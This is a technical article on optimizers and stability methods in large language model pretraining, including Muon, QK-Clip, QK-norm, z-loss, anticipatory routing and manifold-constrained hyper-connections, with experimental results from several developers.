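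The experiments also showed that switching optimizers affects post-training. The model pretrained and fine-tuned with Muon scored 68.0 on GSM8K. The same pretrained model scored 64.9 when fine-tuned with AdamW, and the model pretrained with AdamW and fine-tuned with Muon scored 62.1. A developer that pretrains with Muon should therefore probably keep using it in post-training. Moonshot did so for Kimi K2, in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

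Other developers were testing Muon at about the same time. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, Shah and colleagues (2025) at Essential AI tested it on models of up to 4 billion parameters and varied the data and architecture to check their findings.

### Exploding attention scores

When Moonshot tried to use Muon for much larger models, training became unstable because attention scores grew too large. These scores compare queries with keys, and softmax turns them into weights. They stay moderate in a healthy model, but Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, in which the largest score quickly passed 1,000. A difference of only 10 between two scores gives one token about 22,000 times the weight of the other, so an attention head with scores this large may attend almost entirely to one token. This can waste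 the head, cause loss spikes, or make the run diverge.

Jianlin Su (2025), in *QK-Clip*, traces the growth to the matrices that produce the queries and keys. Leaving out the division by √d, a score can't exceed

‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖ ‖W_q‖ ‖W_k‖

where ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of an input vector and ‖W‖ is a matrix's largest singular value. Normalization limits the inputs, so a score can keep growing only if at least one of the matrices does. If both grow by 10%, the limit rises by 21%.

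Muon probably makes exploding attention scores more likely because its updates are equally strong in all directions. Su, a Moonshot researcher and coauthor of the Moonlight paper, hypothesizes that part of each update is therefore more likely to line up with a direction in which the weights are already large and enlarge them further. Moonlight's weights have a more even spread of singular values than those of its counterpart trained with AdamW, which fits this hypothesis. But Su also found exploding scores in DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with AdamW.

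Tests at Moonlight's size, 16 billion parameters, would not have exposed the problem. Moonlight's largest score rose to about 120 and then fell without intervention. Su says the problem appeared when the team tried to go beyond 100 billion parameters, although the Kimi K2 report shows it at 53 billion. A developer that went straight from a test of Moonlight's size to a trillion-parameter run would have discovered the problem during the production run.

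The team considered several remedies before finding one that worked. Stronger weight decay could in theory have controlled the scores, but it would have significantly reduced performance. Raising it only for the query and key matrices, or lowering their learning rates, did not help. A cap that Google had used in Gemma 2 limited the scores just before softmax, but the underlying query-key products kept growing. QK-norm, which normalizes the queries and keys, was incompatible with Kimi K2's compressed form of attention, which doesn't rebuild the full keys when it generates text. Normalizing only parts of the queries and keys controlled the scores but badly damaged performance on long texts.

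### The QK-Clip rule

Moonshot's solution was to shrink the weights directly. After each optimizer step, the software looks at the largest score S that each head produced in the current batch. If S is above a threshold τ, it calculates

γ = τ / S

and multiplies the head's query and key matrices by √γ each:

W_q ← √γ W_q

W_k ← √γ W_k

Kimi K2 used a threshold of 100. If a head's largest score is 400, γ is 0.25 and the entries of each matrix shrink by half. Every score in that head then falls to a quarter of what the new weights would have given, so the largest is about 100 if the optimizer step itself changed the scores little.

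Kimi K2's queries and keys also have parts that encode position, and all heads in a layer share the position part of the key. Shrinking this shared part would affect heads whose scores are within the limit, so the rule leaves it unchanged and multiplies the position part of the query by the full γ. An early version clipped every head in a layer whenever one exceeded the limit, but the team dropped this after seeing that only a few heads per layer had exploding scores.

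QK-Clip acts only after the update, so it does not change the attention scores or gradients of the current step. It also leaves the value matrices, the experts and the architecture unchanged, so the finished model needs no special code. MuonClip is Moonshot's name for the combination of Muon, weight decay, matched step sizes and QK-Clip.

To test whether clipping does harm, the team trained two mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion parameters, using a threshold of 30 for one of them, much stricter than Kimi K2's 100. The loss curves were almost identical. In Kimi K2's own run of about 220,000 steps, the first attention heads passed the threshold after roughly 7,000 steps, and 12.7% of heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000. After that, every head stayed below the threshold, so no more clipping was needed.

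Moonshot trained the 1.04-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Nobody trained a second copy without QK-Clip, but the behavior of the 53-billion-parameter model is good reason to think the rule, or something like it, was necessary. Su compares the method to an antibiotic, which is direct and effective but perhaps not the most elegant treatment.

### Splitting the optimizer across GPUs

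Muon also posed an engineering problem. In large runs, many groups of GPUs hold copies of the same weights and process different parts of each batch. To save memory, developers usually divide the optimizer's running averages among these groups, a method called ZeRO. This is easy with AdamW because each weight's update depends only on its own gradients, so a GPU can update any slice of a matrix and send back the new weights.

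Muon needs the whole matrix to compute the correct update. Suppose one GPU had only the first row of the earlier example, (8, −3), and another had only the second, (3, 0). Applying Muon to each row separately would give (0.94, −0.35) and (1, 0) instead of (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so the bottom right weight would not change at all.

In Moonshot's first solution, each GPU collected the missing parts of a matrix, calculated the full update and kept only its own slice. This requires modestly more communication than AdamW, which sends 4 bytes per weight to combine the gradients and another 4 to share the updated weights. Muon adds at most 2 bytes per weight, and usually less. The optimizer's work typically takes 1% to 3% as long as the forward and backward passes. Muon also keeps one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two. For a trillion-parameter model with 32-bit averages, this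 saves about 4 terabytes of memory across the cluster.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a different arrangement, in which each GPU gets whole matrices. For the dense parts of the network, an algorithm assigns each GPU a similar load of at most five matrices. Because the loads are never exactly equal, the software pads the smaller ones, which typically takes less than 10% extra memory. The experts are so numerous that they divide almost evenly among the GPUs. DeepSeek also found that Newton-Schulz iterations work well with 16-bit numbers, so it sends the experts' gradients in that format, which halves the communication needed for them.

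Other developers no longer have to solve these problems from scratch. Moonshot released its code, and Nvidia has added a layer-by-layer version of Muon to Megatron-LM, its widely used training library. This version sorts the matrices by size and assigns them to GPUs in turn, then sends the updated weights for later layers while earlier layers are already computing. PyTorch now includes Muon, with an option for Moonshot's step-size correction. A small team can try the optimizer by changing a few lines of code, though splitting its work efficiently across thousands of GPUs takes more effort.

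### DeepSeek-V4 and other adopters

The two trillion-parameter models used similar versions of Muon:

| | Moonlight | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2025 | July 2025 | 2026 |
| Total parameters | 16 billion | 1.04 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 3 billion | 32 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 5.7 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 33 trillion |
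| Largest batch, in tokens | 34 million | 67 million | 94 million |
| Typical size of update | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Newton-Schulz passes | 5 | Not stated | 10 |
| Control of attention scores | None | QK-Clip | Normalized queries and keys |

DeepSeek uses Jordan's coefficients for the first eight passes and then 2, −1.5 and 0.5 for the last two. In the 2×2 example, these ten passes bring both singular values to within 0.1% of 1. DeepSeek-V4's attention design lets DeepSeek normalize the queries and keys, so the model doesn't need QK-Clip. DeepSeek says it chose Muon for faster learning and better stability, although the run still had loss spikes.

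These models still use AdamW for some parameters. In DeepSeek-V4, it updates the embedding table, the output layer that predicts tokens, the normalization weights, and some small terms that control the connections between layers. The normalization weights are lists of numbers, so they have no rows and columns for Muon to balance. The embedding table is a matrix, but each token looks up only its own row, so there is less reason to treat the table as a single transformation.

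The Chinese developer Z.ai also used Muon to train GLM 4.5, according to varunneal. But the K2 Team chose AdamW for its 375-billion-parameter flagship in 2026, and Nvidia originally trained Nemotron-3-Nano with AdamW. Developers rarely disclose the optimizers they tried and rejected, so it is hard to tell how many others have tested Muon and decided against it.

### Nvidia's tests with very large batches

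Muon may be popular partly because it works well with large batches. GPUs have to exchange gradients at every step, so a developer that wants to use more GPUs at once usually needs a larger batch. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its 33 trillion tokens would take about 350,000 steps at its maximum batch size, and nearly a million at the batch size of the K2 flagship. But a larger batch gives the model fewer updates for the same text, and beyond some size each token contributes less.

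Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, tested this at Nvidia. Their models ranged from a dense one with 8 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion, and the training runs used 1 or 3 trillion tokens. The standard batch was 25 million tokens. When the team made the batch larger, it raised the learning rate η in proportion to the square root of the batch size B:

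η′ = η √(B′ / B)

Under the square-root rule, doubling the batch size raises the learning rate by 41%. Averaging over more text makes the gradient less noisy, so the higher learning rate keeps the random part of each update about the same size.

For a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, the results were:

| Test | AdamW, 25 million | Muon, 25 million | Muon, 50 million | Muon, 75 million |
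|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| Programming, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

With a batch three times as large, Muon matched or beat AdamW on everything except programming, where it was 0.3 points behind. At 72 billion parameters, Muon with twice the standard batch size had a lower loss than AdamW with the standard one, and no loss spikes. It averaged higher on programming, 63.5 to AdamW's 59.0, but lower on mathematics, 80.8 to 84.0. That comparison is imperfect because the team increased the batch gradually at the start of the large-batch runs but not in the AdamW baseline.

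AdamW did worse with a batch size of 50 million tokens than with 25 million, even with the same gradual start and learning-rate rule. Khona and colleagues suspect that when gradients are less noisy, AdamW's running average of their squares becomes a poor guide to step size. But they acknowledge that they did not retune the decay rate of that average (β₂), the momentum (β₁) or the small constant ε for the larger batch. An average over 20 steps covers 500 million tokens with the smaller batch and a billion with the larger one, so the best β₂ may well be different. Unequal tuning of this kind has exaggerated the benefits of other optimizers, and a better-tuned AdamW might do better at the larger batch size.

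In a mixture-of-experts model, large batches put the most strain on attention and the other shared parts, because these process every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends each token to 6 of its 384 experts, so with a batch of 94 million tokens and an even load, each expert processes only about 1.5 million.

### A repaired SOAP

Nvidia also tested SOAP, which did better than Muon in Wen and colleagues' longest small-scale runs. SOAP keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, which record how the gradient's rows vary with one another and how its columns do. It uses these averages to rotate the gradient into nearly independent directions, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. With no averaging over time, this gives the same UVᵀ as Muon.

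The standard software saves time by recalculating the rotations only every ten steps or so, and it leaves the current gradient out of the calculation. The rotations were therefore too out of date for early training, when the gradients change quickly. A model with 621 million parameters oscillated but recovered, while the 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by recalculating at every step and including the current gradient.

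They also adopted a newer way of estimating the averages, which makes the calculation less sensitive to rounding errors. For a gradient like the 2×2 example, with singular values of 9 and 1, the largest stretch of GGᵀ is 81 times the smallest. The newer method reduces that ratio to about 9. The repaired version, KL-SOAP, kept a slight lead over Muon for most of the training of a 30-billion-parameter model, and both optimizers stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

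Khona and colleagues recommend KL-SOAP wherever memory allows, but its memory use may rule it out for the largest models. For each weight matrix, it stores two running averages of the same size as the matrix, plus two square matrices for the rows and two for the columns. An expert matrix in Kimi K2 measures 7,168 by 2,048, or 14.7 million weights. KL-SOAP would store about 140 million extra numbers for it, nearly ten times as many as Muon. A developer training a trillion-parameter model would need much more than a slight improvement to justify the extra memory.

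### Do large batches explain the adoption?

Nvidia's results suggest that small tests may have underestimated Muon. lucaslingle's post *AdamW or Muon?* compared the two optimizers at 1.2 billion parameters, with a batch size tuned for AdamW, and found losses of 2.516 for AdamW and 2.514 for Muon. The post calls this margin nontrivial, but it is smaller than the 0.003 that Wen and colleagues required before changing a setting. Production batches are often more than 20 times larger than those in such tests. If AdamW gets worse as batch size grows and Muon does not, the gap could be much larger in a production run.

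However, the smallest batch in Nvidia's main comparison was already 25 million tokens. Separating the effect of batch size from that of model size would require training a large model with a small batch too, which would be slow and expensive. AdamW's weakness with batches of 50 million tokens may also be partly due to how it was tuned.

Moonshot's decision to use Muon does not seem to have depended on large batches. It found nearly a twofold gain in scaling tests with batches of only 0.8 to 2.1 million tokens. Moonshot says it used Muon in Kimi K2 because high-quality text is scarce, so the model should learn as much as possible from each token. Something other than batch size must therefore explain why Wen and colleagues found a gain of only 1.1 times. The choice of hyperparameters is a good candidate, since Qiu and colleagues measured a steady gain of about 1.4 times once they had scaled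 them properly. Large batches probably better explain why developers with very large clusters would keep using Muon than why Moonshot chose it.

Even the lowest estimate of Muon's efficiency gain might have justified using it. A multiplier of 1.1 would save about 9% of the compute, or $45 million on a $500 million run, and the optimizer's extra work would use up only a small part of that. Moonshot could also watch for the most dangerous known failure at every step by logging the largest attention scores. In the earlier break-even example, a developer could accept a 77% chance of failure if it would notice the problem after 1% of the run. A slightly worse final loss would be much harder to notice, which is why Moonlight's AdamW counterpart was worth training.

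## Normalization and other protections against unstable training

Moonshot's QK-Clip controls attention scores, but other numbers inside a network can also grow large enough to disrupt training. Some protections against this have almost no drawbacks, while others slow training or restrict what the model can learn, so developers must choose which to build in from the start and which to add only if needed.

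### What produces a loss spike

Some spikes happen because the optimizer's steps are too large for the shape of the loss. Take one weight w and a loss of ½hw², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so a plain gradient step gives

w ← (1 − ηh) w

Consider gradient descent on the loss ½hw², where w is a single weight and h is the curvature. If h is 10 and the learning rate η is 0.15, each step halves w and flips its sign, so the loss falls. If η is 0.25, each step flips the sign of w but makes it one and a half times as large, so the loss grows with every step. The loss grows whenever η exceeds 2/h, which is 0.2 here. In real networks, curvature tends to rise during training until the learning rate exceeds a limit of this kind. The loss then jumps, the weights move to a region with less curvature, and the loss recovers. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*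 (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) summarizes this account of brief spikes, which other researchers developed.

Attention scores can also grow out of control, as they did in Moonshot's tests with Muon. A score depends on the lengths of the query and the key as well as the angle θ between them:

s = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ / √d

Wortsman and colleagues found that the scores grew because the queries and keys got longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. To test how large scores affect performance, they forced the largest scores in a 10-million-parameter model to various sizes. Performance got worse at around 1,000, and at 10,000 the model did worse than one with no attention or feed-forward layers.

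The output layer has a different weakness. It gives each token in the vocabulary a score yᵢ, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Subtracting 500 from every token's output score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss doesn't stop the scores from all drifting up or down by the same amount. But computers store large numbers less precisely. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighboring numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart, and a difference of 4 between two scores makes one token about 55 times as likely as the other. Wortsman and colleagues saw output scores become very negative toward the end of training in models without weight decay.

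Mixture-of-experts models are prone to outliers, isolated values far larger than the rest. Most experts use the SwiGLU activation function, which multiplies two transformed copies of the input:

SwiGLU(x) = SiLU(xW_g) ⊙ (xW_u)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so if both copies grow tenfold, the result can grow a hundredfold. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes a preliminary run in which the loss spiked as the experts' outputs grew rapidly, even though the team had used the learning rate given by its scaling law. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traces most of its model's spikes to outliers and low precision. It notes that 16-bit rounding can erase the difference between two close routing scores and change which experts a token goes to.

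The training text can also set off a spike. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, found many long, repetitive sequences in the batches where spikes occurred. The institute removed documents in which a short run of tokens repeated 32 times or more, which eliminated many of the gradient spikes but not all. The same sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not a small one, or stop causing one after the data was reshuffled. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) similarly reports that, in small models, skipping the batches that set off spikes and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. The text may trigger the spike, but the model usually has to be vulnerable already.

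### RMSNorm and where to put it

The most common protection is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the typical size of its entries:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

The model learns the gains g, which are the same for every token. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With gains of 1, the vectors (3, 4, 0, 0) and (30, 40, 0, 0) both become (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0).

RMSNorm fixes the average size of a vector's entries but allows a single entry to be large. If nearly all of the vector's length is in one of its d entries, the normalized value of that entry is close to the maximum of √d, or 78 at the K2 flagship's width of 6,144. The K2 Team therefore developed Grouped RMSNorm, which splits the vector into k groups and normalizes each separately, lowering the maximum to √(d/k). With eight groups, for example, it would be 28. *K2-Horizon* reports much better stability in four models of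 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, but the team did not use the method in the flagship.

The position of the normalization matters as well. Many transformers normalize the input to each part of a layer, F:

h = x + F(RMSNorm(x))

Here F can still produce an output of any size. OLMo 2 normalizes the output instead:

h = x + RMSNorm(F(x))

To compare versions, the OLMo team calculated a spike score, the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000. Moving the normalization and normalizing queries and keys each gave poor results alone, but together they reduced the gradient's spike score from 0.108 to 0.069. A team that tested one change at a time and dropped each one that failed would have missed this combination.

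Normalizing the output of the feed-forward networks does not guarantee stability. HybridNorm also does this, and it broke down at 3 billion parameters in tests by Zhao and colleagues. The starting weights seem to matter at least as much as where normalization is placed. In a separate test, the OLMo team shortened the warm-up to provoke spikes. Giving every weight the same initial spread, instead of making later layers start smaller, reduced the spike score from 0.40 to 0.03. The model learned slightly more slowly, but the team made up for this with other settings.

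Leaving out the final normalization, just before the output layer, can severely destabilize training. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested this in models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Versions with the final normalization had no spikes in 25,000 steps, and their gradients never exceeded a size of about 42. Versions without it had 5 to 11 spikes, and one gradient reached 52 million.

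### QK-norm

QK-norm applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys before the model compares them:

s = RMSNorm(q) · RMSNorm(k) / √d

With gains of 1, each normalized vector has length √d, so no score can exceed √d, which is about 11.3 for a head with 128 entries. The learned gains can raise this limit, but a single token's unusually long query or key can no longer produce a huge score.

This protection is much weaker if the model normalizes all the heads in a layer together. If a layer has 32 heads of 128 entries each, the combined query has length √4,096, or 64. If one head takes up nearly all of that length in both the query and the key, its scores can reach 64 × 64 / √128, or about 362. Olmo 3 normalizes all the heads in a layer together. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that when its team trained with the same design and Muon, attention scores kept growing and a few heads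 dominated. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth.

QK-norm also discards the information carried by the lengths of queries and keys. A longer query makes a token's attention more selective, and a longer key makes a token stand out to all the others. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use this information by swapping key lengths between texts. The loss rose by 0.188 in a standard 190-million-parameter model, but by only 0.0001 with QK-norm, because the key lengths barely differed.

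QK-norm seems to have little effect on quality. At 190 million parameters, Tao and colleagues measured a loss on held-out text of 4.19 without QK-norm and 4.10 with it. At 7 billion, the losses were 2.89 and 2.90, and the average benchmark scores were 55.9 and 55.5. Their alternative, which turns length into a pattern of bounded waves, reached a loss of 2.86 and an average score of 56.8, but nobody has shown that it works at production scale.

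*OLMoE* (2024) adopted QK-norm even though it also slowed training, by almost 10%. The percentage is probably smaller in wider models, because the work of normalizing grows in proportion to the width, while the work of matrix multiplication grows with the square of the width.

### Penalties, caps and clamps

The usual protection for the output layer is z-loss, a penalty added to the ordinary loss L:

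L_total = L + 0.0001 (log Z)²

If log Z is 5, the penalty is a negligible 0.0025. If all the scores drift down until log Z is −500, the penalty is 25, far more than the loss itself, so training pushes the scores back up. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 uses a coefficient ten times smaller.

The AliceAI team applied the same kind of penalty to large values in its experts' outputs, which prevented the spike without lowering benchmark scores. It had first tried applying z-loss to the router's scores and changing how it balanced the load between experts, but outliers remained. The penalty acts mainly on large positive values, so it would not directly stop large negative ones.

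A soft cap limits scores by bending them toward a maximum c:

s ← c · tanh(s / c)

With c at 50, a score of 20 becomes 19 and a score of 400 becomes almost exactly 50. The curve is nearly flat at 400, so the gradient is tiny and does little to reduce the original score. This may be why Moonshot found that the products of queries and keys kept growing under a cap.

Clamping cuts off values beyond a limit. OpenAI used it for SwiGLU in gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. The InfiX-V1 team added clamps partway through training, after obvious spikes. It clamped only the last few layers, where it had found the outliers, and capped both of the values that SwiGLU multiplies together at 16. More than 99% of values were well below that, so the change affected only the outliers.

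### Reproducing the problem in small models

In 2023 developers had little idea how to study these failures without large training runs, because training that was stable in a small model could become unstable in a large one with the same settings. Wortsman and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that small models failed in the same ways at high enough learning rates.

They trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and calculated its sensitivity, the average amount by which the final loss ℓ(η) exceeded the best one, ℓ*:

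sensitivity = average over η of [ min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ* ]

The starting loss, ℓ₀, limits how much a failed run can add to the sensitivity. Suppose the starting loss is 10.4, two runs end with losses of 3.0 and 3.1, and a third diverges. The sensitivity is (0 + 0.1 + 7.4) / 3, or 2.5. If a protection lets the third run end with a loss of 3.2 instead, the sensitivity falls to 0.1.

Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates than smaller ones, but adding it let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. Z-loss prevented the drift in output scores. Maximal update parametrization kept the best learning rate steady across model widths, but models still needed QK-norm at high rates.

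The team also predicted instability in a larger model before training it. Every run in which the largest attention score passed 10,000 had diverged, and a curve fitted to smaller models suggested that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01. When the team trained the model at that rate, it diverged, and its largest attention score was close to the forecast.

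The same approach exposed a problem with AdamW's constant ε, which was then usually 10⁻⁸. Gradients shrink as models grow, and when a gradient is as small as ε, the optimizer takes only half the intended step. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a very high learning rate. DeepSeek-V4 uses 10⁻²⁰ for the parameters that AdamW trains.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* supports part of this work at a larger scale. With QK-norm and z-loss in place, the team trained 7-billion-parameter models at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.0012, then lowered each rate to zero. The final losses were almost the same. Two of the rates still gave nearly identical benchmark scores, 73.8 and 73.9, after 2 trillion tokens. But the range was only fourfold, and a rate of 0.003 caused spikes from which training did not fully recover.

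Alibaba's Qwen team tested designs at high learning rates to choose an architecture. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that at four times the best learning rate, the previous design spiked often while the new one stayed stable. The full run of the new 125-billion-parameter model had no spikes. This is encouraging, but the team did not train the old design at full size under the same conditions, so it is unclear how well the test separates good designs from bad ones.

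Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence rather than brief spikes, and the two may have different causes. *Olmo Hybrid* reports that Olmo 3's gradients spiked increasingly often during training, even though Olmo 3 uses QK-norm, z-loss and normalized outputs. The hybrid model's spike score stayed low, but the two runs also differed in data and learning-rate schedule, so the architecture may not be the whole explanation. A developer that has dealt with the two instabilities studied in 2023 should still expect others.

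### DeepSeek-V4's recurring spikes

*DeepSeek-V4* describes "notable instability challenges" in training its two models, even though their design already normalized queries and keys. When the loss spiked, DeepSeek went back to an earlier checkpoint, which worked for a while, but the spikes returned. The spikes consistently coincided with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers, and routing seemed to make the outliers worse.

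The team tried to break this cycle by choosing experts with slightly out-of-date weights. Normally, the weights at step t, written θ(t), both process a token and decide which experts receive it. With anticipatory routing, the current weights still do the processing, but older weights choose the experts:

experts for step t = router(θ(t − Δ))

To do this without keeping two copies of the model in use, the software loads the batch for step t early, at step t − Δ. It runs the batch through the model once, saves the choice of experts, and uses that choice when step t arrives. The extra pass makes training take about 20% longer while this method is in use.

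DeepSeek limited the overhead of anticipatory routing by using it only after spikes. When software detects a spike, it automatically rewinds training a short distance and turns the method on for a while, then returns to normal training. If, hypothetically, the method were active for 5% of a run, the total overhead would be about 1%. DeepSeek calls the overhead negligible but does not say how often spikes occurred or how long the method stayed on.

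DeepSeek also clamped the values inside SwiGLU, keeping the linear part between −10 and 10 and capping the gate part at 10, so their product could not exceed about 100 in size. It used these clamps throughout the training of both models, which suggests that clamping alone did not prevent every spike. DeepSeek reports no harm to performance from either measure, but publishes no comparison that separates their effects.

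The team admits it has no full theory of why the two methods work. Anticipatory routing plausibly helps because its delay weakens a feedback loop, in which an unusual update changes the routing at once, and this can send more unusual tokens to the same expert and enlarge that expert's next update. But without a theory or a separate test, another developer can't know whether the methods would fix its own model. DeepSeek had to accept that uncertainty because it needed to finish the run.

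### Hyper-connections

DeepSeek dealt with another instability before the V4 runs. Ordinary residual connections carry information up the network in a single stream. Hyper-connections, introduced by other researchers in 2024, replace it with several parallel ones, usually four. The model learns how to mix them:

X′ = BX + C F(AX)

X holds the streams. A combines them into the input to layer F, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the streams with one another. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that B accounted for 0.022 of a 0.027 reduction in loss.

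B is also the dangerous part, because its effects compound. Suppose there are two streams and every layer mixes them with

B = [1.1 0.3; 0.3 1.1]

Two equal streams grow by a factor of 1.4 at each layer, or about 3,200 over 24 layers. DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter test model showed similar growth, with worst-case amplification peaking at about 3,000. Its loss jumped unexpectedly at around step 12,000.

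Manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC, require B to be doubly stochastic. No entry can be negative, and every row and every column must add up to 1. An example is

B = [0.7 0.3; 0.3 0.7]

If the streams hold 10 and 2, this matrix changes them to 7.6 and 4.4, which still add up to 12. Multiplying any number of such matrices gives another doubly stochastic matrix, so depth no longer amplifies the signal. To produce one, the software makes all the entries positive, then repeatedly divides each column and each row by its sum. DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds, so the result is approximate. In the test model, the signal was amplified at most by a factor of about 1.6.

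| Benchmark | Ordinary connections | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

The unconstrained version still did much better than ordinary connections, so a developer looking only at final scores might well have adopted it. The amplification was the sign that it could fail in a deeper model. The constrained version kept nearly all the gains, and its advantage in loss shrank only slightly as models grew from 3 billion to 27 billion parameters. Using four streams requires moving much more data in and out of memory, but after extensive engineering, training took only 6.7% longer. DeepSeek then used mHC in V4.

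*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the constraint is too strict because it limits what the model can express, and that the small errors left after 20 rounds can accumulate across layers. The Qwen team also uses four streams but leaves out the mixing matrix B. A learned gate controls how each layer reads from the streams, and the team found in stress tests that this gate was a main source of stability.

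### Ways to limit the commitment

Developers can deal with some problems after a run starts. The K2 Team, for example, used a monitor that restarts the run or returns it to an earlier checkpoint when the loss behaves abnormally. Its earlier *K2-V2* (2025) shows that most spikes in that run came in the first 40% of training, when there was less work to lose. But DeepSeek's experience shows that returning to a checkpoint may only delay the problem if the weights or the design are causing it.

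Some protections, such as anticipatory routing and QK-Clip, act only when needed. QK-Clip, for example, stopped acting partway through Kimi K2's training. Using protections this way reduces overhead, but developers must write and test the software before they know whether they will need it.

Changing the architecture during a run is more drastic. Marin, an open research project, did this with a 32-billion-parameter model and published the details. The team left out QK-norm because its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both been stable without it. The 32-billion-parameter model's loss spiked often but recovered, and many outside observers thought this was acceptable.

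The team responded with progressively stronger measures. At about 56,000 steps, it cut the maximum size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.2. At about 72,000, it began limiting unusually large weight updates and also tried skipping them. These measures may have softened the spikes but did not stop them. Around step 80,000, the loss jumped and did not come back down to its previous level. Rebuilding the optimizer's running averages helped for a few thousand steps. A run that switched to Muon looked promising at first but also failed, though the team had not tuned Muon properly.

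Finally, the Marin team added QK-norm to the checkpoint from step 80,000, kept the other weights, and raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first because the attention layers had to adapt. It recovered after about 10 billion tokens, or 6.5 billion according to Marin's log from the time, and the spikes disappeared. Starting again would have meant repeating 2.7 trillion tokens of training, about 270 times as many as the 10 billion needed for the recovery. The team admitted in the log that it had been "too proud, too foolish" to use QK-norm earlier.

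The finished model averaged 65.2 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 63.2 for the similarly sized OLMo 2, so adding QK-norm late did not ruin it. No second run used QK-norm from the beginning, so it is unknown whether the late change did any lasting harm. QK-norm is also unusually easy to add partway through, because it rescales queries and keys but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Replacing the whole attention mechanism would be riskier.

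The Marin team concluded in its log that a team can change something major during a run and be fine. One success is not enough to make this a safe plan, but Marin had little to lose by trying, since its run was failing. OpenAI also changed GPT-4.5's training while it was under way. The OLMo team was much more cautious. It discovered that two versions of the software for z-loss gave the same loss but slightly different gradients. Although it saw no harm to the model, it discarded the affected stretch and retrained from the point where the versions had diverged.

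Developers can also introduce a risky technique in stages. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with full attention for the first trillion tokens, about 3% of its training, and introduced sparse attention when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens. It first briefly trained the indexer, the component that picks which parts of the text to attend to, and then trained the model with sparse attention for most of the run. DeepSeek trained the larger V4-Pro with full attention for longer.

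The Qwen team waited until after the main pretraining to make its full-attention layers sparse. For 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, it trained only the indexer, which learned to imitate the existing attention. Up to that point, the team could have abandoned the technique and lost very little. MiniMax also added its sliding windows late, but they damaged performance on long texts. One possible reason for the difference is that an indexer can learn to find distant information, whereas a fixed window excludes it.

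### Are stabilizing techniques a form of insurance?

Developers might adopt a protection without much evidence that they need it if it adds little to the cost of training and a failed run would be expensive. If so, stabilizing techniques should spread faster than techniques meant to improve performance.

In the earlier example of a $500 million run, a failure 30% of the way through cost $450 million, including the cost of the delay. A protection is therefore worth paying for if it reduces the chance of such a failure by more than its own cost divided by $450 million.

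| Protection | Extra training time | Cost | Required reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory routing, used for 5% of the run | 1% | $5 million | 1 percentage point |
| QK-norm, at OLMoE's 10% loss of speed | 11% | $56 million | 12 points |
| Anticipatory routing, used throughout | 20% | $100 million | 22 points |

Protections that take the least compute are easy to justify, and some developers use them as a precaution. *Training nGPT* (2026) kept a limit on unusually large gradients as a "conservative safeguard", even though turning it off made little difference to the final result. OLMoE used QK-norm even though it slowed training substantially, but QK-norm also slightly lowered the model's loss, so stability was not the only benefit.

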